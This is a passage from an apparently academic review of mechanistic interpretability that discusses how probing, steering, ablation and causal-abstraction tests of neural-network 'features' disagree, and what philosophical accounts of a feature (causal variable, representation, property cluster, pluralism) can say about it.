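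A probe can predict the effect of ablation better than the gradient does. In the last example, ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 for half the inputs and leaves it at 0 for the others, so the average change is −0.5, exactly as the probe predicted. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes to a unit, and setting the unit to zero can be a large change.

Guo and colleagues compared the predictions with real interventions on latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked 39 latents for this task by how their activations relate to the answer. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as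 much. Gradients predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, by a rule that required the gradient method to do better, so it only illustrates the problem. For a prompt about Italy in the same set of examples, ablating ten latents together made "Italian" less likely, although the gradients had predicted the opposite.

Across all single-latent ablations that had some effect, gradients predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and probes in only 17 to 35 per cent. Each probe read only the last token position, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there. The comparison counted these zero predictions as wrong, so a score below the 50 per cent expected from chance doesn't show that the probes pointed the wrong way. When the probes used averages over positions, they predicted zero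 for hardly any latents. Their sign still differed from the gradient's in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, so they remained unreliable in some models.

Gradients predict the effects of steering less well as the push gets stronger. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the largest attribution also had the largest steering effect per unit of strength. It did in all 28 for small pushes, in 16 when the push equalled the latent's highest observed activation, and in 5 when the push was five times that activation. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3. Gradients would therefore be a poor guide to interventions like the one on the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which was set to ten times its highest normal value.

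### Likely answers instead of concepts

So far, we have assumed that the probe and the steering vector both concern the property in their label. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in question answering, directions that supposedly represent correctness, safety or social bias instead track how likely the model is to give each answer.

An answer basin is the set of continuations that give the same answer, such as "4", "four" and a worked solution that ends in 4. The basin's mass is the total probability of those continuations. Under the hypothesis, activations at the end of a question reflect how concentrated the probability is on a few answers, and activations at the end of an answer reflect that answer's mass. Correct answers are usually more likely than wrong ones, so a direction that tracks likely answers can be mistaken for one that tracks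 correct answers.

To separate correctness from likelihood, Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on two kinds of correctly labeled answer pair. In the first kind, the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and in the second, a lower probability. They tested the probes on new questions, using three datasets and four models, against a baseline that used the average log probability of each answer's tokens. Probes trained on the first kind always chose correct answers more often than the baseline did, while probes trained on the second kind always did worse.

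They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which one the model rated more likely. On a set of science questions, these probes picked the correct answer 70 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for the baseline. A probe can therefore appear to detect correctness even when its training data contains no correct answers.

The steering experiment used Gemma 3 4B and a fixed vector, the average difference between activations for correct and wrong answers. Steering with this vector favoured whichever answer was already more likely, whether it was correct or wrong. A researcher who tested the vector only on questions the model usually gets right would wrongly conclude that it promotes correctness.

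These results show that probability can account for much of what such probes and vectors do. They don't rule out a separate representation of correctness, because a probe trained on pairs where probability and correctness go together can succeed by learning either. The steering result comes from one model, and most of the experiments used questions with a fixed list of answers. The hypothesis also doesn't cover latents for subjects like the Golden Gate Bridge, which activate on ordinary text where there is no question to answer. It does suggest repeating Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiment with true and false answers to which the model assigns equal probability, as a further check on their results.

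### Which disagreements a correction removes

If a probe and a steering vector concern one quantity and only need correction, as in one of the diagnoses from measurement theory, the correction should predict how well each direction steers. Sadeghi and Becker tried a simple version. They assumed that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects behaviour. A direction $w$ should then steer with this fraction of the effect of the mean difference:

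$$\frac{S(w)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_w}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\cos(w, \Delta\mu)$$

Here $a_w$ is how hard researchers can push along $w$ before reaching the limit on side effects. If the cosine is 0.25 and they can push 1.5 times as hard, the prediction is about 0.38. In all six combinations, the formula correctly predicted which part of the path steers best. It was less accurate about the size of the effect, as the predictions for the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ show:

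| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 |

For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the angle between the two directions is enough to explain why a good probe steers weakly, without assuming a second kind of feature. In the other four cases, the probe steers better than the formula predicts. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference also seems to affect behaviour. In Gemma, the mean difference has a large component that neither detects nor steers.

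Probing more token positions removes another part of the disagreement. In Guo and colleagues' ablations, a probe at the last position missed between 9 and 53 per cent of latents, depending on the model. Averaging over positions reduced this to at most 2 per cent, but these probes still greatly overestimated the typical effect.

In an SAE, the encoder vector works like a probe and the decoder vector like a displacement. Arad and colleagues steered with decoder vectors and still found latents with high input scores and output scores near zero, such as the one for "primary". Converting a probe into a displacement can't help with these latents, because the steering already used a displacement. They need another explanation. For example, later layers may not use the direction, or steering may affect tokens the score doesn't count.

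The conversion also can't correct a mislabeled direction. If a direction labeled "correctness" tracks how likely an answer is, its probe and steering vector may agree perfectly after the conversion and still fail whenever the likely answer is wrong. Only examples where a likely answer is wrong or a correct answer is unlikely can reveal the error.

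## Accounts on which a feature is one thing

Some latents will still pass one test and fail another after researchers have made every correction they know of. Anyone who thinks that "feature" names one thing then has to explain what that thing is and how a test can miss it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers apply the word to neurons, directions and parts of circuits, which are all internal units that people can intervene on. But a feature can't be defined as anything people can intervene on, because that would include every direction, even a random one. Stricter definitions include a variable in the network's computation, a state that represents something, and whatever makes the tests tend to agree.

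### A variable in the computation

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that some of the usual criteria for a unit with a single meaning are evidence that it has one meaning, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two are constitutive, meaning that they define what it is to have one meaning. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

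A rash is evidence of measles, but having measles means being infected with the virus, and a rash can have other causes. Similarly, a coherent set of activating inputs would be evidence of a feature. A short description would be convenient but not necessary, because a latent could correspond to a real variable that nobody has a word for.

Extended from single meanings to features in general, the account has four premises:

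1. The network carries out a computation whose variables people can discover.
2. A feature is one of those variables.
3. The tests provide evidence about the variable and don't define it, so a test can be wrong.
4. Interventions can show which variables the network has.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of the first premise, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) adopt the second. They treat a feature as a node in a causal graph, with an input side that determines its value and an output side that determines what the value changes. On this view, the description and control tests both seem relevant because each examines one side.

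For the cubes and eggs, the account also favours splitting a "red cube" latent into "red" and "cube". The network reads colour and shape separately, so the split better explains what the next layer does. One objection is that the researcher chooses the level of detail, so features would depend on the researcher too. A defender can accept that the researcher chooses the level but reply that the network determines whether a split helps at that level.

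### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a precise version of the fourth premise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate between their states so that interventions on the network have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. Two squares and two smiling faces match, because the pictures within each pair are the same. An obvious algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

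$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad \text{answer} = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A simplified version of their example network takes inputs of 0 or 1 and has four hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

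The network outputs 1 if $h_1 + h_2 = h_3 + h_4$, and 0 otherwise. No single unit corresponds to $B_2$. For example, $h_3$ is 0 when $x_3 = x_4$, but also when $x_3 = 0$ and $x_4 = 1$. But $h_3$ and $h_4$ together correspond to $B_2$, which is 1 exactly when both are 0.

Researchers check the match with interchange interventions, which patch some units' values from a source input into a run on a base input and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Here the base is $(0,0,1,1)$ and the source is $(0,0,0,1)$:

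| | Base | Source | Base with the swapped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_2$ in the algorithm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(h_3, h_4)$ in the network | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Network's answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network and the algorithm agree. If researchers swapped only $h_3$, the network would still answer 1, contrary to the algorithm's prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

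In trained networks, variables seldom line up with neurons. Geiger and others looked for this algorithm in a network trained on the task and couldn't match its variables to sets of neurons. They found a match after rotating the activation space. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map, to the activation $h$, swap some coordinates of $\varphi(h)$, and reverse the map to get an ordinary activation. If $\varphi$ is a rotation and they swap one coordinate, this is the same as patching along a direction.

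### When any network matches any algorithm

Whether an algorithm matches a network depends heavily on the choice of alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map $\varphi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, that each input has its own activation at every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

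If only one input produces an activation, that activation identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then look up the input, work out what value $B_2$ would have, and store that value in one coordinate. When researchers swap the coordinate, the reverse map can produce whatever activation makes the network give the required answer, even if the network doesn't compute $B_2$.

Flexible maps also succeed in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained them on Pythia models that had to supply the missing name in sentences about two people. The maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had earlier made similar arguments against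 loose definitions of when a physical object carries out a computation.

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps behaved as a good test should, matching the 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm only late in training, roughly as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. A linear limit could also miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. They add that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

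*Parasite Features* shows that a linear limit doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two coordinates of an activation, $(c, s)$, are involved when a network adds two-digit numbers. The first is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 if they don't, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, and later layers would add $10s$ to the answer. Consider the linear map and its inverse:

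$$\varphi(c, s) = (c,\; s - c), \qquad \varphi^{-1}(u, v) = (u,\; u + v)$$

For 27 + 64, the coordinates are $(1, 0)$ and the map gives $(1, -1)$. For 18 + 11, nothing carries, so the map gives $(0, 0)$. Replacing the first mapped coordinate for 27 + 64 with the one for 18 + 11 gives $(0, -1)$, which the inverse map turns into $c = 0$ and $s = -1$. The answer falls from 91 to 81, as it would in an algorithm with a "carry the one" variable. The reverse swap raises 29 to 39. The test gives a perfect score, although the network never uses $c$.

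The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature, and treats the patching illusion described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case. Its experiments found one for carrying in Llama 3.1 8B, using a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. Removing those two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1. The paper acknowledges that backup components could be hiding a larger role. In Pythia 1B, a similar map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule English doesn't have.

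### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a match under any map counts as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, because it gives researchers control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down.

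This requirement rules out many of the matches that flexible maps produce. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But parasite features worked on new prompts of the same kind, so researchers need to test on different kinds of input as well as on held-out examples.

As a further check, *Parasite Features* proposes moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recording the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, prompts with plural subjects already lie where interventions produce plural verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separates the prompts is perpendicular to the direction that changes the output. In the addition example, prompts differ in $c$ but all have $s = 0$.

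The fourth premise therefore needs qualifying. A match under interventions is evidence of a variable only if the map is restricted, the match extends to new kinds of input, and the output changes because of the variable's ordinary variation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

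### Several right answers for one network

The first premise assumes that there is such a thing as *the* computation a network carries out. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example that puts this in doubt. Suppose a circuit for the matching task stores whether the first pair is the same ($D_1$) and the final answer ($D_2$), and never separately stores whether the second pair is the same. Anyone can still recover that value, because the second pair is the same exactly when $D_1 = D_2$:

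| Stored: first pair same ($D_1$) | Stored: final answer ($D_2$) | Recovered: second pair same ($B_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each combination of $D_1$ and $D_2$ corresponds to exactly one combination of $B_1$ and $B_2$, so the original algorithm describes this circuit too. But changing $B_1$ alone requires changing both $D_1$ and the way the circuit computes $D_2$. The match under interventions is exact, though many people would deny that the circuit really uses $B_2$.

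Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such alternatives are in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, each with about 536 possible interpretations. When they started from algorithms and looked for matching places in the network, they found 159 perfect mappings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) raises the same concern about sparse autoencoders, whose latents are only one of many ways to divide up the activations.

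Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters if a network has more than one explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let people predict and change the network's behaviour, so several can be good at once. Similarly, a sailor can give a ship's position equally well by latitude and longitude or by distance and bearing from a lighthouse. On this view, a feature can still be defined as a variable, but only relative to a description, so a network would have no single list of features.

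Other researchers try to restore uniqueness with stronger assumptions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can identify an abstraction when many low-level variables have similar functions, and tests this on simulated systems and a network that does arithmetic. Language models may not meet this condition on the variables.

A stricter definition of a match, *constructive* abstraction, also helps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level one. The circuit above fails if $B_2$ needs its own group, because recovering $B_2$ takes both $D_1$ and $D_2$. But applied directly to neurons, this rule would also reject the trained network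 whose variables appeared only after a rotation, so researchers must still decide which changes of coordinates to allow.

### A state that represents something

Another unified account starts from representation instead of computation. Williams and colleagues describe a feature, in the sense of a vehicle, as a part of a system whose function is to encode information about something and so drive appropriate behaviour. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed conditions in 2023 for when a network's activations represent a property on a given task:

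- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

If a feature is a representation in this sense, the description test mainly provides evidence about the first condition and the control test about the second, so neither test alone could define a feature.

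The information condition is easy to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, states it in terms of mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

Here $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about property $z$, and $H(z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after observing state $R$. If half of all passages mention rain, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A latent that correctly classifies 90 per cent of both rainy and dry passages leaves about 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about rain. Any amount above zero satisfies the condition, so by that standard nearly everything carries information about nearly everything else. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it.

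To exclude such cases, the use condition has to require that the system use the *information*. Yetman notes that someone could use the map to soak up spilled milk. The map would then have an effect, but the effect wouldn't depend on where it shows the streets. A control test can succeed in a similar way if a strong push on the latent changes the output through a pathway that normally doesn't respond to what the latent detects. To establish use, one has to show that the latent's ordinary changes in response to rain affect the output.

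### Whether one task is enough

Yetman's main criticism is that Harding's conditions tie representation to single tasks. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also between any other two points in the city. If having the map explained only the first trip, it would explain too little. Yetman therefore asks for "robust" behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists when circumstances change slightly. Yetman sets four conditions for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

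Suppose a latent affects whether a model completes a sentence with "umbrella" but doesn't affect its answers to questions about the weather. On Harding's account, the latent may represent rain for the first task and not for the second. On Yetman's account, it would need to contribute to a wider range of behaviour about rain to count as representing rain.

Harding's restriction has a practical defence, which Yetman largely grants. Experiments always use particular tasks, and a claim about one task is easier to test than a general one. Researchers could start with claims about one task and extend them as the latent passes tests on more tasks. They would still need to specify how many tasks are enough before dropping the restriction.

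### Whether a feature must be able to be wrong

The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. In the matching task, suppose both faces are smiling but someone sets $B_2$ to 0. The network then treats the faces as different and gives the wrong answer because the value of $B_2$ is false.

To apply the condition to a trained network, researchers must decide what the state is supposed to represent. When Ronge and colleagues' latent labelled "references to coffee" activates on "coffin", the activation is an error if the latent represents coffee, but correct if it represents the token "coff". Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar problem with whole algorithms. If a network makes a mistake, there is always a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake as a rule, so the network follows that algorithm without error. To say that the network misrepresents anything, researchers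 have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. They need a reason to prefer it, such as that it predicts better on new inputs or that further training tends to correct the mistake.

Yetman rejects the condition because a system can succeed when its state is inaccurate or fail when its state is accurate. A driver whose map is correct only about the highways will do well by staying on them, while someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A state's accuracy therefore doesn't explain success or failure by itself, since the outcome also depends on how the system uses the state.

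These examples show that a good theory shouldn't equate representing correctly with succeeding. They are a weaker argument against requiring that error be *possible*, because calling part of the driver's map incorrect already assumes that the map can misrepresent the city. If nothing could count as an error, "rain" and "whatever activates this latent" would describe the latent equally well, and labeling it "rain" would add nothing.

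### Whatever makes the tests agree

The third account borrows from the philosophy of biology. Members of a species share many traits, but no single trait is essential, and hybrids blur the boundaries between species. The philosopher Richard Boyd called kinds like this homeostatic property clusters. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) summarises his idea as saying that the properties tend to occur together because of causal mechanisms, and that membership can be a matter of degree. For species, the mechanisms include reproduction and shared ancestry.

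Applied to neural networks, the argument would be that a unit that passes one of the description, reconstruction and control tests tends to pass the others, that some mechanism explains why, and that a feature is whatever that mechanism produces. Training is the obvious candidate for the mechanism. If information about rain helps to predict later words, training favours early layers that encode it and later layers that use it. A unit produced this way would respond to rain, account for some of the activation and affect the output.

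The weakest premise is that the tests do tend to agree, since description and steering scores have so far shown little agreement. A defender can reply that noise and faulty scores hide part of the agreement, but the reply should make a prediction. Suppose a single common cause has a correlation of $a_i$ with the score on test $i$, and the rest of each score is independent. Then the correlation between two tests is

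$$r_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

Three positive correlations can often be fitted this way, so they provide little evidence. With four tests, the account makes a stronger prediction:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

For example, suppose the common cause correlates at 0.9 with description, 0.4 with reconstruction, 0.5 with control and 0.6 with agreement with a probe. All three products are then 0.108. If the description test and the probe were also both biased toward common phrases, their correlation would be higher than the common cause alone would make it, and the three products would no longer be equal. Even a good fit would not show what the cause is.

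The evidence about the mechanism is mixed. Elhage and colleagues observed that the same features form reliably across models, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that far fewer latents are stable when the network has random weights. Both findings suggest that training matters. But Heap and colleagues found high description scores in random networks, so a unit can have one of the marks of a feature without any learning. This needn't refute the account, because a unit that has the mark for a different reason may not count as a feature, just as biologists don't count whales as fish when the similar shape has a cause other than ancestry.

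When the tests disagree about a latent, whether it is a feature on this account depends on why a mark is missing. An albino tiger is still a tiger, because it has the right ancestry and something specific prevented the usual colouring. Likewise, a latent that training produced in the normal way could still be a feature if a backup component hides the effect of ablating it. If the mechanism was only partly at work, there may be no definite answer.

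Systematic disagreement between the tests would be a bigger problem. If Arad and colleagues' split between early latents with high input scores and late latents with high output scores persists after researchers correct for how the scores work, the latents would look more like two clusters than like imperfect members of one kind.

### One inert latent under each account

*Parasite Features* describes a thought experiment in which a latent's role is certain. One neuron is added to a copy of a language model, and its value is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a latent that activates when the neuron is positive and whose decoder vector points along that neuron. The label "feminine subject" predicts the latent's activations perfectly, and deleting the latent makes the autoencoder's reconstruction worse. But neither steering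 nor ablating the latent can change the model's output, because the neuron has no outgoing connections.

The causal-variable account requires the variable to be causally relevant, so the latent is not a feature under it. This requirement is necessary because causal abstraction alone would let researchers match the neuron to an algorithm with a gender variable that affects nothing. A linear map could also combine the neuron with a direction that controls verbs, and the resulting parasite feature would pass an interchange test.

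Under Harding's conditions, the latent doesn't represent gender because, although it carries information about gender, the system doesn't use it on any task. Yetman's account doesn't strictly rule the latent out. The latent meets only the information condition, but Yetman presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. However, Yetman does treat a causal role as necessary when denying that a map represents its own ink.

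On the common-cause account, whether a latent is a feature depends on where it came from. Somebody added this neuron by hand, so training didn't produce it, and its resemblance to a feature is superficial.

The accounts separate when training leaves a similar latent behind. Information that an early layer writes to the residual stream can remain there after the last layer that reads it. Suppose a latent in a late layer detects the subject's gender only for this reason:

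| Account | Inert neuron added by hand | Leftover from training |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variable | Not a feature | Not a feature at this layer, though one at earlier layers |
| Representation (Harding) | Not a feature | Not a feature at this layer, though one at earlier layers |
| Common cause | Not a feature | Probably a feature, but an atypical one |

The second rain latent is harder to classify than either of these, because later layers may use it even though it failed the control test. If its ordinary activity affects the output, and another unit compensates whenever researchers ablate it, all three accounts could count it as a feature. If it is a leftover like the gender latent, only the common-cause account could.

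## Accounts on which "feature" names several things

The unified accounts disagree about whether a latent left over from training is a feature. A pluralist would say that "feature" has several meanings and the latent fits some of them, so no further question remains once researchers know what activates the latent and what changing it does.

There are several kinds of pluralism, and evidence for one isn't always evidence for another. The table shows what each position could say about a rain latent that fits its label but doesn't change what the model writes about rain:

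| Position | What there are several of | The rain latent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational pluralism | Concepts, one for each test | A description feature but not a control feature |
| Purpose-relative pluralism | Good ways to divide up a network | A feature for someone searching for text about rain, but not for someone trying to stop the model from mentioning it |
| Pluralism of levels | Objects of study, such as neurons, latents and circuits | Perhaps part of a larger group that does affect the output |
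| Eliminativism | Precise terms that should replace "feature" | A detector of rain, which is all anyone needs to say |

### A concept for each test

Strict operational pluralism holds that each test for features defines its own concept, as Bridgman held that each way of measuring length does. The main argument for it is that some disagreements between tests remain after every known correction. For example, Arad and colleagues' latent for "primary" activates on the word but doesn't steer the model towards it. Researchers who use separate concepts can't take evidence for one as evidence for another.

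Hempel objected that giving each test its own concept multiplies concepts without end, and the objection is serious here. Ablation, steering and patching can give three different results for one unit, so the control test alone would define at least three concepts. Ablating to zero and ablating to the average would also have to define separate concepts. Researchers would end up with a long list of narrow results that had no bearing on one another.

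Novick and Haueis (2023), in *Patchworks and operations*, offer operationalists a way to limit the number of concepts. They describe some scientific concepts as patchworks. Each patch is one way of using a term, with its own technique, property, scale and range of objects, and certain relations between the patches hold the concept together. Their example is hardness in materials science:

- Rockwell and Brinell tests measure how well a material resists denting.
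- A durometer measures how well it resists squeezing.
- A dry sand test measures how well it resists wear.

The denting and squeezing tests both work on nylon, and engineers can calibrate them to give consistent values. The denting and wear tests agree about a chromium carbide knife but disagree about one made of tool steel. Novick and Haueis still count all three as tests of hardness because the tests share a reasoning strategy, which is to find a measurable form of resistance to mechanical force and assign values to it.

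Ablation, steering and patching also share a strategy, which is to change a unit and measure the effect on the output, so they can belong to one concept of control even when they disagree. The description test doesn't fit this strategy because it measures what activates the unit without changing the network. A strategy broad enough to cover both, such as "find a link between a unit and a property", would also cover a random direction that correlates slightly with rain by chance. The patchwork approach therefore reduces the number of concepts but leaves description and control separate.

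### Features that depend on the question

According to purpose-relative pluralism, the right features depend on what researchers want to know. Lawrence Chan, who used to work on mechanistic interpretability, places features on a spectrum. At one end, each feature is a single memorised input. In the middle, features sort inputs into classes, which Chan calls case analysis. At the far end, features are the true units of the network's computation. In the cubes and eggs example, the features would be individual pictures at the first end, four kinds of object in the middle, and colour and shape at the far end.

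A network that does simple arithmetic shows what each kind of description is good for. Suppose it takes two whole numbers from 0 to 9, adds them, and answers whether the sum is more than 9. Three descriptions predict all 100 answers correctly:

| Description | Units | Prediction for 12 and 1 | Prediction for 4 and 5 if researchers add 1 to the stored sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised cases | 100 pairs of numbers | None | None |
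| Case analysis | 10 classes, one for each first number, with a cut-off for the second | None | None |
| Computation | The sum | Yes | The answer changes from no to yes |

Only the description that uses the sum covers new numbers and interventions. But someone who cares only about numbers up to 9 can verify the network completely by checking all 100 pairs. If the ten classes are right, case analysis reduces that work to at most 20 tests, because a tester has to check only the numbers on either side of each cut-off. Software engineers use the same method when they divide a program's inputs into classes that it should treat alike.

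Sometimes memorised cases are the right units. A language model has probably memorised celebrities' birthdays, because no simple rule predicts them. And the true units of computation are hard to find even in small networks. Chan and others studied one that does modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. By checking every input, they found that its MLP in effect multiplies sines and cosines, but they couldn't explain how. Chan later guessed that the MLP used the identity

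$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

with straight-line segments approximating the two squares. Further work showed that it was actually approximating a trigonometric integral. As far as Chan knows, researchers have definitely identified true units of computation only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

Even if the right features depend on the purpose, an explanation can still be wrong, because different purposes can't make two contradictory mechanisms both real. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms.

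A pluralist can reply that the purpose determines the question but not the answer. The three descriptions of the arithmetic network are compatible, because the list of cases and the ten classes both follow from the rule about the sum. Two accounts of how the network calculates that sum could contradict each other, and then at least one would be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose several criteria for choosing between explanations, including simplicity and fruitfulness. They define fruitfulness as the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when they formed it:

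$$\text{fruitfulness}(E) = P(\text{new data} \mid E)$$

### Why one list of features may be incomplete

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues against the idea that one list of features could completely describe a network. Smith calls this idea the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the claims that a network represents everything it computes with as directions and that each direction has one meaning people can understand. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

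One of Smith's arguments concerns variables that have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter to know when to stop. The counter has a clear role, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar counter, the texts that activate it might have nothing obvious in common.

Smith also argues that a latent's role can depend on context. In small Pythia models, some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. But the examples that most strongly activated these latents across a whole dataset suggested more specific roles, so a single label for each would miss one role or the other.

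The most far-reaching argument is that a system can know something without storing it in any one place. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess program chooses its moves by consulting an internal picture of the board. It still has to choose a move on that internal board, and it can't keep consulting further internal boards forever. At some point it must be built to move knights correctly without looking up a rule about knights. Similarly, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, might prefer one move to another after searching 200 moves ahead. The preference comes from the whole search, and there may be no place in the program that records the reason for it.

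Smith's arguments count more against a complete list of features than against a single meaning for "feature". The counter is a variable with a causal role, so it is a feature on the causal-variable account even if nobody can label it. A defender of that account can also accept that networks do some things without features. But the arguments do support one part of purpose-relative pluralism, the claim that a list of features can be good enough for finding examples of what a network represents but not for showing that the network represents nothing else.

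### Neurons, latents, subspaces and circuits

Researchers who study different parts of a network may be answering different questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* develops this view into six principles for moving from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. Each principle can be put as a question:

| Principle | Question |
|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | How much of the result depends on how researchers measured it? |
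| 1. Object | Is a neuron, latent, circuit or something else the right thing to study for this behaviour? |
| 2. Use | Does the network use the information, or only contain it? |
| 3. Role | What does the component do, apart from making some difference? |
| 4. Organisation | How do the components' roles depend on one another? |
| 5. Invariance | What stays the same across conditions and networks? |

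The principles come partly from the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists found single neurons that respond to faces or to bars at a certain angle, and some proposed that cells like these explain how the brain represents objects. Later work studied the information that many neurons carry jointly, and then how their activity changes over time. Neuroscientists also replaced the broad question of how the brain recognises objects with narrower ones about what information neurons represent, how the brain transforms it and how other brain areas use it.

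Several experiments show why the narrower questions need different evidence. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from many brain areas, but activity in only some of them predicts how people categorise it. When researchers suddenly silence one song area in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but birds with permanent damage to the area recover. Sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so its immediate effect isn't a reliable measure of what the area does.

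An experiment on mice shows how redundancy can hide a mechanism. While a mouse waits to move, neurons in both halves of its brain keep up activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Silencing only one half could not have shown that the two halves can restore each other.

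Research on artificial vision networks has a similar history. Researchers found units that respond to particular objects, then learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task. Yet changing some interpretable units did affect a network's output. The paper therefore recommends treating the choice of what to study as a hypothesis, since single neurons may be the right choice for only some behaviours.

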